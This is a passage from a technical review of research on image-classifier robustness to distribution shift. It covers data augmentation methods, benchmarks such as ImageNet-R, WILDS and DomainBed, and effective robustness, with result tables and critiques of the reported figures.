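A variant called Noise2Net dispenses with trained networks. It passes each photograph through four blocks of random convolutions, and each block adds a faint filtered version of its input to that input:

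output = x + ε · f(x)

Here f has random weights, and ε, a random number between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength. Noise2Net draws new weights for every batch of images and new filter sizes for every epoch, and each image in a batch gets its own filters. Unlike DeepAugment, it runs during training, so it doesn't require storing distorted copies of the dataset. It is similar to the random convolutions of Xu and colleagues but uses several layers instead of one.

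The remaining changes concern architecture and data. Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) modules average each of a layer's features over the whole image and use the averages to strengthen some features and weaken others. CBAM, the convolutional block attention module, does the same and also weights some locations more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues count both as self-attention, though neither compares every pair of locations as a transformer does. Their larger models were deeper and wider networks, chiefly ResNet-152. They tested pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a superset of ImageNet-1K with about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and also tested a network pretrained on Instagram images.

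### Error on renditions

The generalization gap in the last column is the error on ImageNet-R minus the error on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-200.

| Network | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-200 error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9% | 7.9% | 56.0 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 62.8% | 7.0% | 55.8 |
| + CBAM | 63.2% | 7.0% | 56.2 |
| + adversarial training | 68.6% | 25.1% | 43.5 |
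| + speckle noise | 62.1% | 8.1% | 54.0 |
| + style transfer | 58.5% | 8.9% | 49.6 |
| + AugMix | 58.9% | 7.1% | 51.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 57.8% | 7.5% | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2% | 8.0% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7% | 6.8% | 51.9 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions by 10.7 points, about twice as much as either method alone or using a network three times as deep. They also lowered the error of a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 57.5% to 47.9%, so the benefit isn't limited to ResNet-50. Still, the best ResNet-50 misclassified more than half of the renditions.

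These results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that only in-distribution accuracy matters. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix does no better than plain ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but it does far better on renditions. The networks with CBAM, with ImageNet-21K pretraining and with AugMix all have an error of about 7% on ImageNet-200, but their errors on ImageNet-R range from 58.9% to 63.2%.

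The results also count against the hypothesis that gains on synthetic corruptions do not carry over to real-world shifts, at least in its strong form. AugMix and DeepAugment use none of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Together they reduced ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 53.6%, and they also reduced its error on renditions, which were not generated by software. Hendrycks and colleagues call this clear evidence against the hypothesis. However, the size of a gain on ImageNet-C poorly predicts the size of the gain on renditions. AugMix and ImageNet-21K pretraining reduced mCE by almost the same amount, to 65.3% and 65.8%, but AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 5.0 points and pretraining by only 1.1.

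Texture bias plausibly explains the pattern, since style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all distort texture and all helped. Hendrycks and colleagues infer this from the error rates, without measuring shape bias. Style transfer also has a slightly unfair advantage on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, because it shows the network brushwork during training. AugMix and DeepAugment use no artworks and did about as well, so familiarity with art can't fully explain the improvement.

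Later evidence suggests that the texture explanation is incomplete. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They measured shape bias, reliance on coarse or fine detail, and the band of detail in which noise does the most harm. No single measure explained how well the networks did across several kinds of test, and networks with stronger shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. Gavrikov and Keuper argue that some earlier studies found clearer relationships because those studies compared different architectures or looked at only one kind of training.

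With DeepAugment, ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R was 60.3% using EDSR alone, 58.5% using CAE alone and 57.8% using both. (The published gap for EDSR, 55.1 points, must be a mistake, since the two error rates differ by 52.4.) Noise2Net, a random, untrained network, reached 57.6%, and all three together reached 56.0%. Noise2Net did as well as the two trained networks combined, which suggests that the variety of the distortions matters more than what the damaged networks had learned. This also makes special tuning to ImageNet-R a less likely explanation for the results, a possibility worth checking when one group designs both a test and the winning method.

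*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) suggests why AugMix combines so well with DeepAugment. AugMix supplies many images that are close to the original photograph, which DeepAugment and style transfer produce few of. By the same reasoning, combining DeepAugment with style transfer should add little. In the paper's tests, adding AugMix to either method brought a notable gain in every case.

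The attention modules did not help much. CBAM lowered the error on renditions by 0.7 points and the error on ordinary photographs by 0.9. SE made things worse on all three larger networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tried:

| Network | ImageNet-200 error without SE | with SE | ImageNet-R error without SE | with SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 7.1% | 6.7% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
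| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 6.8% | 5.9% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

In every row, SE raised the network's accuracy on photographs and lowered it on renditions, which is further evidence that the two can move in opposite directions.

### When a smaller gap means a worse network

It is tempting to read the gap as a measure of robustness, and Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes do so. Adversarial training shows the danger. It has the smallest gap in the ResNet-50 table, 43.5 points against 56.0 for the plain network. But the gap is a subtraction:

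plain ResNet-50: 63.9 − 7.9 = 56.0

with adversarial training: 68.6 − 25.1 = 43.5

The second network made more mistakes than the first on renditions and over three times as many on ordinary photographs. Its gap was smaller only because accuracy fell more on the photographs than on the renditions. A network that guessed at random among 200 classes would have an error of 99.5% on both sets and a gap of zero.

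The gap can also mislead by widening when a model improves, so it is informative only alongside the two errors behind it. CBAM lowered both errors but widened the gap slightly, from 56.0 to 56.2 points. In a milder case, Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of random convolution on ResNet-18. The version with a gap of 37.0 points recognised 35.8% of renditions, fewer than the 37.4% recognised by the version with a gap of 46.3 points. Both beat the plain network's 33.1%.

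Adversarial training can improve accuracy on renditions if the attacks are moderate, despite the earlier poor result. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a series of ResNet-50s, each trained against stronger attacks than the last. The ordinary network, trained without attacks, recognised 36.2% of the renditions. Moderate attacks raised this to about 39%, and the strongest lowered it to about 33%. Accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set fell from 76% to 56% over the same range. Hendrycks and colleagues took their adversarially trained network from another group's paper, and it had probably been trained against attacks too strong to help with renditions.

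### The Instagram result

A ResNeXt-101 that Facebook pretrained on Instagram images and their hashtags, then trained on ImageNet-1K, had by far the lowest error on ImageNet-R, at 24.2%. The same architecture had an error of 57.5% without the Instagram images. Hendrycks and colleagues left the Instagram-pretrained network out of their main table.

The paper's text reports this improvement as "37.5%", and Hendrycks and colleagues repeat the figure in the supplement to the published version. It is wrong by either usual calculation, since the error fell by 33.3 percentage points, or 58% of its original value.

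Hendrycks and colleagues discount the result because people post a lot of art on Instagram. ImageNet's makers excluded renditions, but there is no reason to think that Facebook did. For a network trained on thousands of cartoon dogs, another one is not a distribution shift. Without access to the training images, they couldn't tell how many renditions these included, so they relied on ImageNet-21K, which they regarded as the better-controlled comparison. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the error by only 1.1 points, so they concluded that pretraining hardly helps with renditions.

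The objection to the Instagram result is reasonable, but the conclusion about pretraining goes too far. The Instagram set has about 70 times as many images as ImageNet-21K, so the two differ in size as well as content. The small gain from ImageNet-21K could mean that more photographs don't help, or that 14 million images are too few. Testing the explanation requires controlling what goes into the training data, which later researchers could do. For anyone who only wants a classifier that recognises drawings, it doesn't matter whether the ability came from general robustness or from having seen drawings.

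The result also limits one of the paper's headline claims, that the new augmentation beats pretraining on 1,000 times as much labelled data. This is true on ImageNet-C, where ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 44.5% with DeepAugment and AugMix and 51.7% with Instagram pretraining. On ImageNet-R, pretraining does better, with an error of 24.2% compared with 47.9% for DeepAugment and AugMix.

### Real blur and simulated blur

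Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, allowed a more direct test of whether gains on synthetic blur carry over to real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues compared each network's error on these photographs with its average error on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Simulated blur error | Real blur error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59% | 54.8% |
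| + CBAM | 62% | 56.5% |
| + adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| + speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| + style transfer | 61% | 56.7% |
| + AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| + DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

The two columns rank the networks in almost the same order. Everything that reduced the error on simulated blur also reduced it on real blur, and adversarial training made both worse. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a useful stand-in for real-world corruption. Gavrikov and Keuper's experiments are consistent with this. Of their 48 networks, the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was best at recognising photographs with the fine detail filtered out, which is much like blurring them.

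Simulated and real blur rank the methods similarly, but the sizes of the gains agree less well. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. AugMix alone cut it by 11 and 4.3 points. ImageNet-21K pretraining cut it by 6 and 3.9, so a larger share of its gain carried over to real blur. Pretraining and the deeper ResNet-152 did about as well as AugMix or DeepAugment on real blur, though they trailed by 3 to 5 points on simulated blur. These comparisons are rough because there are only 1,000 photographs, but they suggest that tests on simulated blur correctly identify which methods help while exaggerating the advantage of data augmentation. This may be partly because some of the Flickr photographs are hard to classify for reasons other than blur.

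The ResNet-152 row in the original table seems to mix normalized errors with a mean of raw ones. It lists errors of 67%, 81%, 66% and 74% for the four simulated blurs and a mean of 58%, but those four numbers average 72%. The same four numbers appear for ResNet-152 in the paper's main ImageNet-C table, where each error is a percentage of AlexNet's. The two tables give ResNet-50's errors in both forms, which makes it possible to convert the four numbers to raw errors. The results are roughly 54%, 66%, 52% and 59%, which average 58%, so the mean is probably right and the four entries are wrong. Those entries make ResNet-152 look worse on blur than ResNet-50, when it is better.

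### What single runs can show

Wang et al., Xu et al. and Hendrycks et al. all report one number per method on these test sets, without showing how much it would change if they trained the network again. Results vary between training runs because the network starts from random settings and sees the images in random order. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that changing only the random seed could move accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by about half a percentage point, even for networks that shared the same pretraining.

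Chance differences between training runs affect accuracy more on shifted images than on ordinary photographs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet that differed only by chance. After he allowed for the limited number of test images, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.18 on ImageNet-R and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, two runs of the same method will often differ by a few tenths of a point on ImageNet-R, and occasionally by half a point or more.

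By that measure, the gains of 5 points from AugMix and 10.7 from AugMix with DeepAugment are too large to be luck. Noise2Net's 0.2-point advantage over DeepAugment is too small to be meaningful, and CBAM's 0.7-point difference is doubtful. SE's harm of 0.3 points on ResNet-101 could be chance, but its harm of 1.3 and 1.6 points on the other two networks is harder to dismiss. PAR's gain of 1.0 point on ImageNet-Sketch is probably real, if AlexNet's results vary no more than ResNet-18's.

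Jordan also found that runs that happened to do well on ImageNet-R tended to do well on ImageNet-Sketch (R² = 0.14), which he attributes to the many sketch-like images in both. Results on almost all other pairs of test sets were nearly unrelated.

Even with repeated runs, two networks can differ in more than the change under study. When Hendrycks and colleagues retrained some networks with different code meant to do the same thing, ResNet-50's mCE was 80.6% instead of 76.7%, a 3.9-point difference that is larger than the effect of some interventions. The benefit of depth was similar in both sets of runs, with ResNet-152 ahead by 7.4 points in one and 6.6 in the other. Gavrikov and Keuper add that researchers often copy scores from earlier papers, including some whose test images were prepared differently. When they tested their own networks in one consistent way, plain ResNet-50 had an accuracy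 of 36.16% on ImageNet-R, almost exactly what Hendrycks and colleagues had found, so at least the baseline is reliable.

All the networks in these experiments were also convolutional. The main findings held for more than one convolutional design. Greater depth helped ResNet, ResNeXt and DPN, and random convolutions helped both AlexNet and ResNet-18. The experiments did not test whether the same changes would help a transformer. The same augmentations did much less when the country or the viewpoint changed, so results on drawings and blur do not predict results on those shifts.

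## Shifts of country, camera and viewpoint, and the finding that no method helped everywhere

Paintings and blurred photographs change how an object is depicted. In practice, the objects themselves or the camera position may also change, even when the pictures are ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested such changes with StreetView StoreFronts (SVSF) and DeepFashion Remixed (DFR).

### Storefronts in France

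The SVSF test used five ResNet-50 networks trained on the North American storefronts from 2019, one in the ordinary way and the other four each with a different kind of data augmentation. The table gives the share of storefronts that each network assigned to the wrong type of business.

| Training | In-distribution | Older camera | 2018 | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 28.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
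| + speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
| + style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| + DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| + AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 27.7% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected accuracy. All five networks made fewer mistakes on storefronts from 2017 than from 2018, although 2017 is further from the year of the training images. Because so little accuracy was lost, there is almost nothing for a robustness method to recover, and only the French test set is useful for telling good methods from bad ones.

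In France the error roughly doubled, whatever the augmentation. AugMix lowered the error by 1.3 points in France and 0.6 in North America. DeepAugment, which had cut ResNet-50's error on renditions by 6 points, raised the error by 2.4 points in France and 3.3 in North America, so it made the network worse at recognising storefronts in general. Perhaps its smears and strange colours spoil the lettering on shop signs, though nobody has tested this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation may mainly counteract texture bias, or that existing augmentations are not diverse enough to imitate a change as complex as a different style of building.

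Some of the extra errors in France may have causes other than distribution shift. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with photographs of wheat fields. A network trained in some countries may miss wheat heads in others because the fields look different from those in its training images, or because the wheat there grows more densely and is harder for any network to detect. To separate the two causes, they trained a second network on images that included some from the test countries. Its accuracy there was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the network trained without them, so the unfamiliar fields do account for a large loss.

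The same check can also show that distribution shift isn't the cause of a performance gap. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether people suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Predictions were much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training on those groups or locations alone didn't reduce the disparity. They suspect that the records were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for a network trained on French storefronts, so it is unclear how much of the 29.5-point rise such training would remove.

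A change of equipment may do more harm elsewhere than the change of camera did in SVSF, where the effect was mild. The Camelyon17 dataset in WILDS has microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. A network trained to spot tumours was 93.2% accurate on new images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on images from a hospital outside it.

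### The constant gap on clothing

DFR images can show several garments at once, so Hendrycks and colleagues scored the networks by mean average precision (mAP). For each of the 13 garment types, they ranked the test images by the network's score for that garment. Precision at a given rank is the share of images down to that rank that show the garment, and average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks of the correct images. Suppose two of five images show a skirt and the network ranks them first and third. Precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, so average precision is 83%. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all garment types, and higher is better.

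In the next table, "shifted" is the average over eight test sets with a changed size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. Random erasure augments training images by deleting rectangles from them to imitate occlusion.

| Network | In-distribution mAP | Shifted mAP | Gap | Garment not worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 55.1 | 22.5 | 50.5 |
| + ImageNet-21K pretraining | 80.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 63.0 |
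| + Squeeze-and-Excitation | 77.4 | 55.3 | 22.1 | 52.9 |
| + random erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 22.5 | 53.4 |
| + speckle noise | 78.9 | 55.8 | 23.1 | 55.7 |
| + style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 23.1 | 58.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 23.4 | 54.6 |
| + AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 23.1 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 22.9 | 57.7 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the highest mAP both in distribution and under shift, but it did nothing to the gap:

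ordinary ResNet-50: 77.6 − 55.1 = 22.5

with pretraining: 80.8 − 58.3 = 22.5

The other methods changed the gap by less than a point in either direction. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that only in-distribution accuracy appears to matter on this dataset.

Pretraining raised mAP on garments that nobody was wearing from 50.5 to 63.0, which accounts for almost half of its total gain over the eight test sets. On the other seven it gained only 1.9 points on average, less than the 3.2 it gained in distribution. The average gap stayed the same because the large improvement on unworn garments offset a slight widening of the gap on the rest. A gain of 12.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance, especially as this isn't the test set with only 480 images. ImageNet-21K has many classes of clothing, so the pretrained network may already have seen coats on hangers and shirts laid flat.

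Random erasure imitates occlusion, but it did no better than style transfer on heavily occluded garments. It raised mAP from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer, which has nothing to do with occlusion, raised it to 43.2.

Some of the DFR scores are hard to explain by the named attribute alone. The training images show partly hidden garments, and ResNet-50 had an mAP of 77.6 on new images of that kind but only 51.5 on garments with little or no occlusion, which should be easier to see. It scored 48.7 on photographs taken with a medium zoom and 73.3 on those with a large zoom, even though the training images have no zoom and are therefore closer to the medium-zoom set. The sets may differ in which garments they contain. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of images that show the garment, so rare garments lower the mAP even if the network is just as good at recognising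 them.

There are two other possible reasons why nothing closed the gap. First, the type of task may be at fault as well as the type of shift, since Basart reports that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to tasks with several labels per image. Second, the training set has only one level of each attribute, except that it mixes side and back views, so a network that has seen only medium-sized garments has no chance to learn to ignore size. By contrast, Koh and colleagues deliberately gave WILDS training images from several hospitals, cameras or regions, because a network that has seen varied stains can learn to ignore the differences.

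### From six test sets to "robustness is multivariate"

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize their results in a table they call highly simplified. A plus means evidence that the method helps. A minus means either no evidence that it helps or evidence that it doesn't, and a blank means they didn't test it.

| Test set | Pretraining | Larger models | Augmentation | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
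| ImageNet-R | − | + | + | − |
| ImageNet-A | + | + | − | + |
| ImageNet-C | + | + | + | + |
| Real Blurry Images | + | + | + | + |
| SVSF | | | − | |
| DFR | − | − | − | − |

Every method has at least one minus, so "The Many Faces of Robustness" concludes that "no evaluated method consistently improves robustness". It suggests that earlier researchers reached conflicting conclusions because each had measured a different thing under the same name. A single number works well for ordinary accuracy, because networks that are better on ImageNet are also reliably better on other tasks after further training. The paper's multivariate hypothesis is that robustness has no such number, because no single property of a model wholly determines how it performs under natural shifts. The paper therefore recommends testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

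The blanks weaken the first conclusion because Hendrycks and colleagues tried only augmentation on the change of country, the most damaging shift in SVSF. Their results don't show whether a larger network, self-attention or pretraining would help on images from France.

The conclusion also depends heavily on DFR. Without it, larger models would have no minuses, and self-attention and pretraining would have minuses only on ImageNet-R. Pretraining's minus on ImageNet-R also depends on setting aside the much better result of the network pretrained on Instagram. Only augmentation has minuses on two test sets besides DFR.

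The results marked with a minus sign also differ widely, as the measured changes in the table below show. Each entry is the improvement over an ordinary ResNet-50, in the units of that test set, so entries can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Real Blurry Images (error) | ImageNet-A (accuracy) | ImageNet-R (error) | DFR (shifted mAP) | SVSF, France (error) |
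|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 instead | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.0 | not tested |
| Self-attention (CBAM; SE on DFR) | 6.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | not tested |
| AugMix | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 10.9 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | not tested |

None of these changes made the network worse on any test set where Hendrycks and colleagues tried it, though the smallest gains could be due to chance. AugMix helped at least a little on all six test sets. The sentence about consistency is therefore true only if "helping" means helping substantially, or helping more under shift than on ordinary test images.

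Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply that stricter standard consistently. They give pretraining a minus on DFR because its gain of 3.2 points under shift only matches its gain in distribution. They give self-attention a plus on Real Blurry Images for a gain of 2.2 points, although CBAM also lowered the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 1.5 points.

The multivariate hypothesis is better supported than the table of signs because it doesn't depend on DFR or SVSF. AugMix beat ImageNet-21K pretraining by 3.9 points on renditions but lost to it by 7.6 points on ImageNet-A. A single robustness score for each network couldn't account for both results. However, ImageNet-A favours networks that differ most from an ordinary ResNet-50, and a comparison of a few methods can't rule out that some future network will be best on every shift.

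A newer benchmark, *CNS-Bench* (2025), suggests that robustness to even one kind of shift is hard to reduce to a single number. It tests image classifiers as a change, such as snow or a cartoon style, grows gradually stronger. Networks failed a few at a time as the snow increased, while most failures under the cartoon style came at about the same strength. For some shifts the ranking of the networks changed with the strength, so mild and severe tests could give different answers about which network is more robust. Larger networks did better, partly because they were more accurate to begin with.

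### Algorithms designed for unfamiliar domains

Other groups tested domain generalization methods, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. These methods train on images from several labelled sources, or domains, such as different hospitals, and use the domain labels to find what the domains have in common. The baseline is standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which ignores the domain labels and minimises the average loss over all the training images.

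Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight such algorithms. Their testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, including two of handwritten digits and PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, they held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

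They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings, because a researcher who peeks at the test domain can make almost any algorithm look good:

| How the researchers chose the settings | ERM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Accuracy on the test domain itself | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

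No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. Leaving out the two digit sets changes little, with CORAL then leading ERM by 64.1% to 63.8%. Those sets could have hidden real differences in the average, since nearly every algorithm scored about 52% on one and 98% on the other under the first rule.

ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier algorithm. They suspect the gain came from strong augmentation, careful tuning and using a ResNet-50 where most earlier work had used a ResNet-18. If so, larger models and augmentation were helping under shift after all, and earlier researchers had credited the gains to their algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz haven't confirmed this explanation, because they didn't remove these factors one at a time.

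They also had doubts about their own datasets. Nobody has shown that a network trained only on photographs can be expected to recognise cartoons, and anyone who needed a cartoon classifier could label a few cartoons. They recommended medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

Koh and colleagues ran such tests in WILDS. They compared ERM with three algorithms. CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss. Their results on four of the image datasets were:

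| Dataset and shift | ERM, in distribution | ERM, shifted | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: animals at new camera traps (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: tumours at a new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: cells from new laboratory batches (accuracy) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW: later satellite images, worst region (accuracy) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

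Macro F1 is the average of per-species scores that combine missed animals and false alarms, so rare species count as much as common ones. CORAL's small gain on camera traps is the only improvement over ERM in the table. On Camelyon17, runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, so the ranking there is unreliable. The algorithms did help on one text dataset for detecting toxic comments. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%, but the training data already included that group as a minority.

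WILDS can't show how often real-world shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the loss was large. They considered several other real shifts, including changes of product category in Amazon reviews, but left them out because the losses were modest.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor readings, and again found that no method was consistently best. A method called MBCD beat ERM by 5.1 points at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, but came last at diagnosing motor faults, 0.8 points below ERM. Their summary calls the gains of specialised methods marginal, which understates some of them, since MOOSA, the best method for motor faults, beat ERM by 8.3 points.

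These three comparisons support the finding by Hendrycks and colleagues that success on one shift is a poor guide to success on another. They don't confirm the conclusions about pretraining, augmentation or model size, because every algorithm within a comparison used the same kind of network and largely the same training recipe.

### Pretraining and augmentation on other data

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including larger networks, pretraining, augmentation and domain generalization. Four of their six datasets consist of simple objects, such as coloured shapes, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

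They describe each image by its label, such as shape, and one other attribute, such as colour, and define three shifts by how the attribute is distributed in training. In the test set, all combinations of label and attribute are equally common.

- **Spurious correlation:** the attribute goes with the label in training, for example if most hearts are red.
- **Low-data drift:** some value v of the attribute is rare in training, so p_train(v) is much smaller than p_test(v).
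- **Unseen data shift:** p_train(v) = 0 while p_test(v) > 0, as when the test set has green shapes and the training set has none. At least two other colours must appear in training, so that the network can learn to ignore colour.

The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different value of an attribute, such as turning a red heart blue, did best on spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet did best on low-data drift and ranked near the top on unseen values, though mainly because of its results on the simple objects. On Camelyon17, augmentation or a domain generalization algorithm called DANN did best, and on iWildCam a transformer or a basic fully connected network did.

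Randomly changing the colours was essential on two of the sets of simple objects, where colour is irrelevant to the label, but harmful on the tissue images. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps if it imitates a way the test images vary, and can otherwise waste the network's capacity. This fits the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, since distorting texture imitates some of how paintings differ from photographs, but very little of how images differ between North America and France.

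Wiles and colleagues say that, unlike DomainBed, they found real progress over ERM. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the largest gains Wiles and colleagues found came from pretraining and augmentation, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already given ERM strong augmentation and fine-tuned pretrained networks on most datasets. Wiles and colleagues found that domain generalization algorithms themselves brought limited improvement and were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation.

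Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a larger successor study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They trained over 100,000 models with 26 methods on eight datasets, including clothing, wildlife and satellite images, using the same three shifts alone and in combination. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one, and simple augmentations such as AugMix did best overall.

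That seems to contradict the multivariate hypothesis, but the two groups define a kind of shift differently. Jeon and colleagues count red shapes that are rare in training and red shapes that are missing from it as two kinds of shift, and a network that learns to ignore colour will cope with both. Hendrycks and colleagues compared changes in how the pictures look, such as brushwork, blur and architecture, and learning to ignore one of these need not help with another.

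Pretraining on much larger collections has since made some of these tests easier. On PACS, where ERM had reached 85.7%, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of up to 98.6% from a linear classifier that used domain information and features from large pretrained models of the CLIP and DINO families. CLIP learns by matching web images with their captions, and DINO learns from images without labels. Such models were probably trained on many drawings, so their PACS scores are weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

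Jeon and colleagues found that large pretrained models, including CLIP, did well on simple datasets under shift but much worse on complex real-world ones. The choice of test set therefore still matters for these models.

At least one later method did help on a wide range of shifts. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) trains a copy of a CLIP-type model further on ImageNet, then averages the weights of the copy and the original. When the copy counted for 30% of the average, the resulting model was more accurate than the original on all five shifted test sets. Accuracy rose from 48.2% to 53.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, for example, and from 77.6% to 80.1% on ImageNet-R. On the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, the method also beat ordinary further training. It would still get a minus against the original model by the stricter standard, because accuracy rose by 10.6 points on ordinary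 ImageNet photographs but by an average of only 5.2 on the shifted sets.

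## Comparisons across hundreds of trained models

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about a network and retrained it. Taori and colleagues instead gathered 204 ImageNet classifiers, most of them already trained by other groups, and looked for patterns across them. They ran the classifiers in 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions in total. This observational design covers far more methods than one group could train, but nobody controlled how the networks differ from each other.

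The collection has 78 standard models, which learned from ImageNet-1K with no special attention to robustness. Another 86 have a robustness intervention such as adversarial training, unusual data augmentation or a modified architecture. A further 30 learned from much more data, for example Instagram images or JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images. (These counts add up to 194, so the published breakdown is ten models short.)

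Most of the test conditions are software-made corruptions and adversarial attacks. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests built from two sets of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two of the video tests use single frames. The other two are stricter and count a prediction as wrong if the network misclassifies any of several neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person.

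### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues start from the problem that a model can be more accurate on shifted images without being more robust. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, while model B has 90% and 76%. B recognises more of the shifted images, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. B's one-point lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

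Their solution is to ask how accurate a standard model would be on the shifted images if it had the same accuracy on ordinary ones. They call this prediction β. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. To find β, they plot the standard models' two accuracies against each other and fit a straight line. They first put both accuracies through the logit transform, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts as more progress than going from 50% to 51%. It also gave the straightest lines. The fitted line is

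logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

with w and b estimated separately for each shift.

The two example models have no published baseline, so take an invented one with w = 1 and b = −ln 2, which means that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Half of that is 2 to 1, or 66.7%. For 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. So

ρ(A) = 75 − 66.7 = 8.3

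ρ(B) = 76 − 81.8 = −5.8

The exact figures depend on the invented baseline, but A ranks ahead under any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

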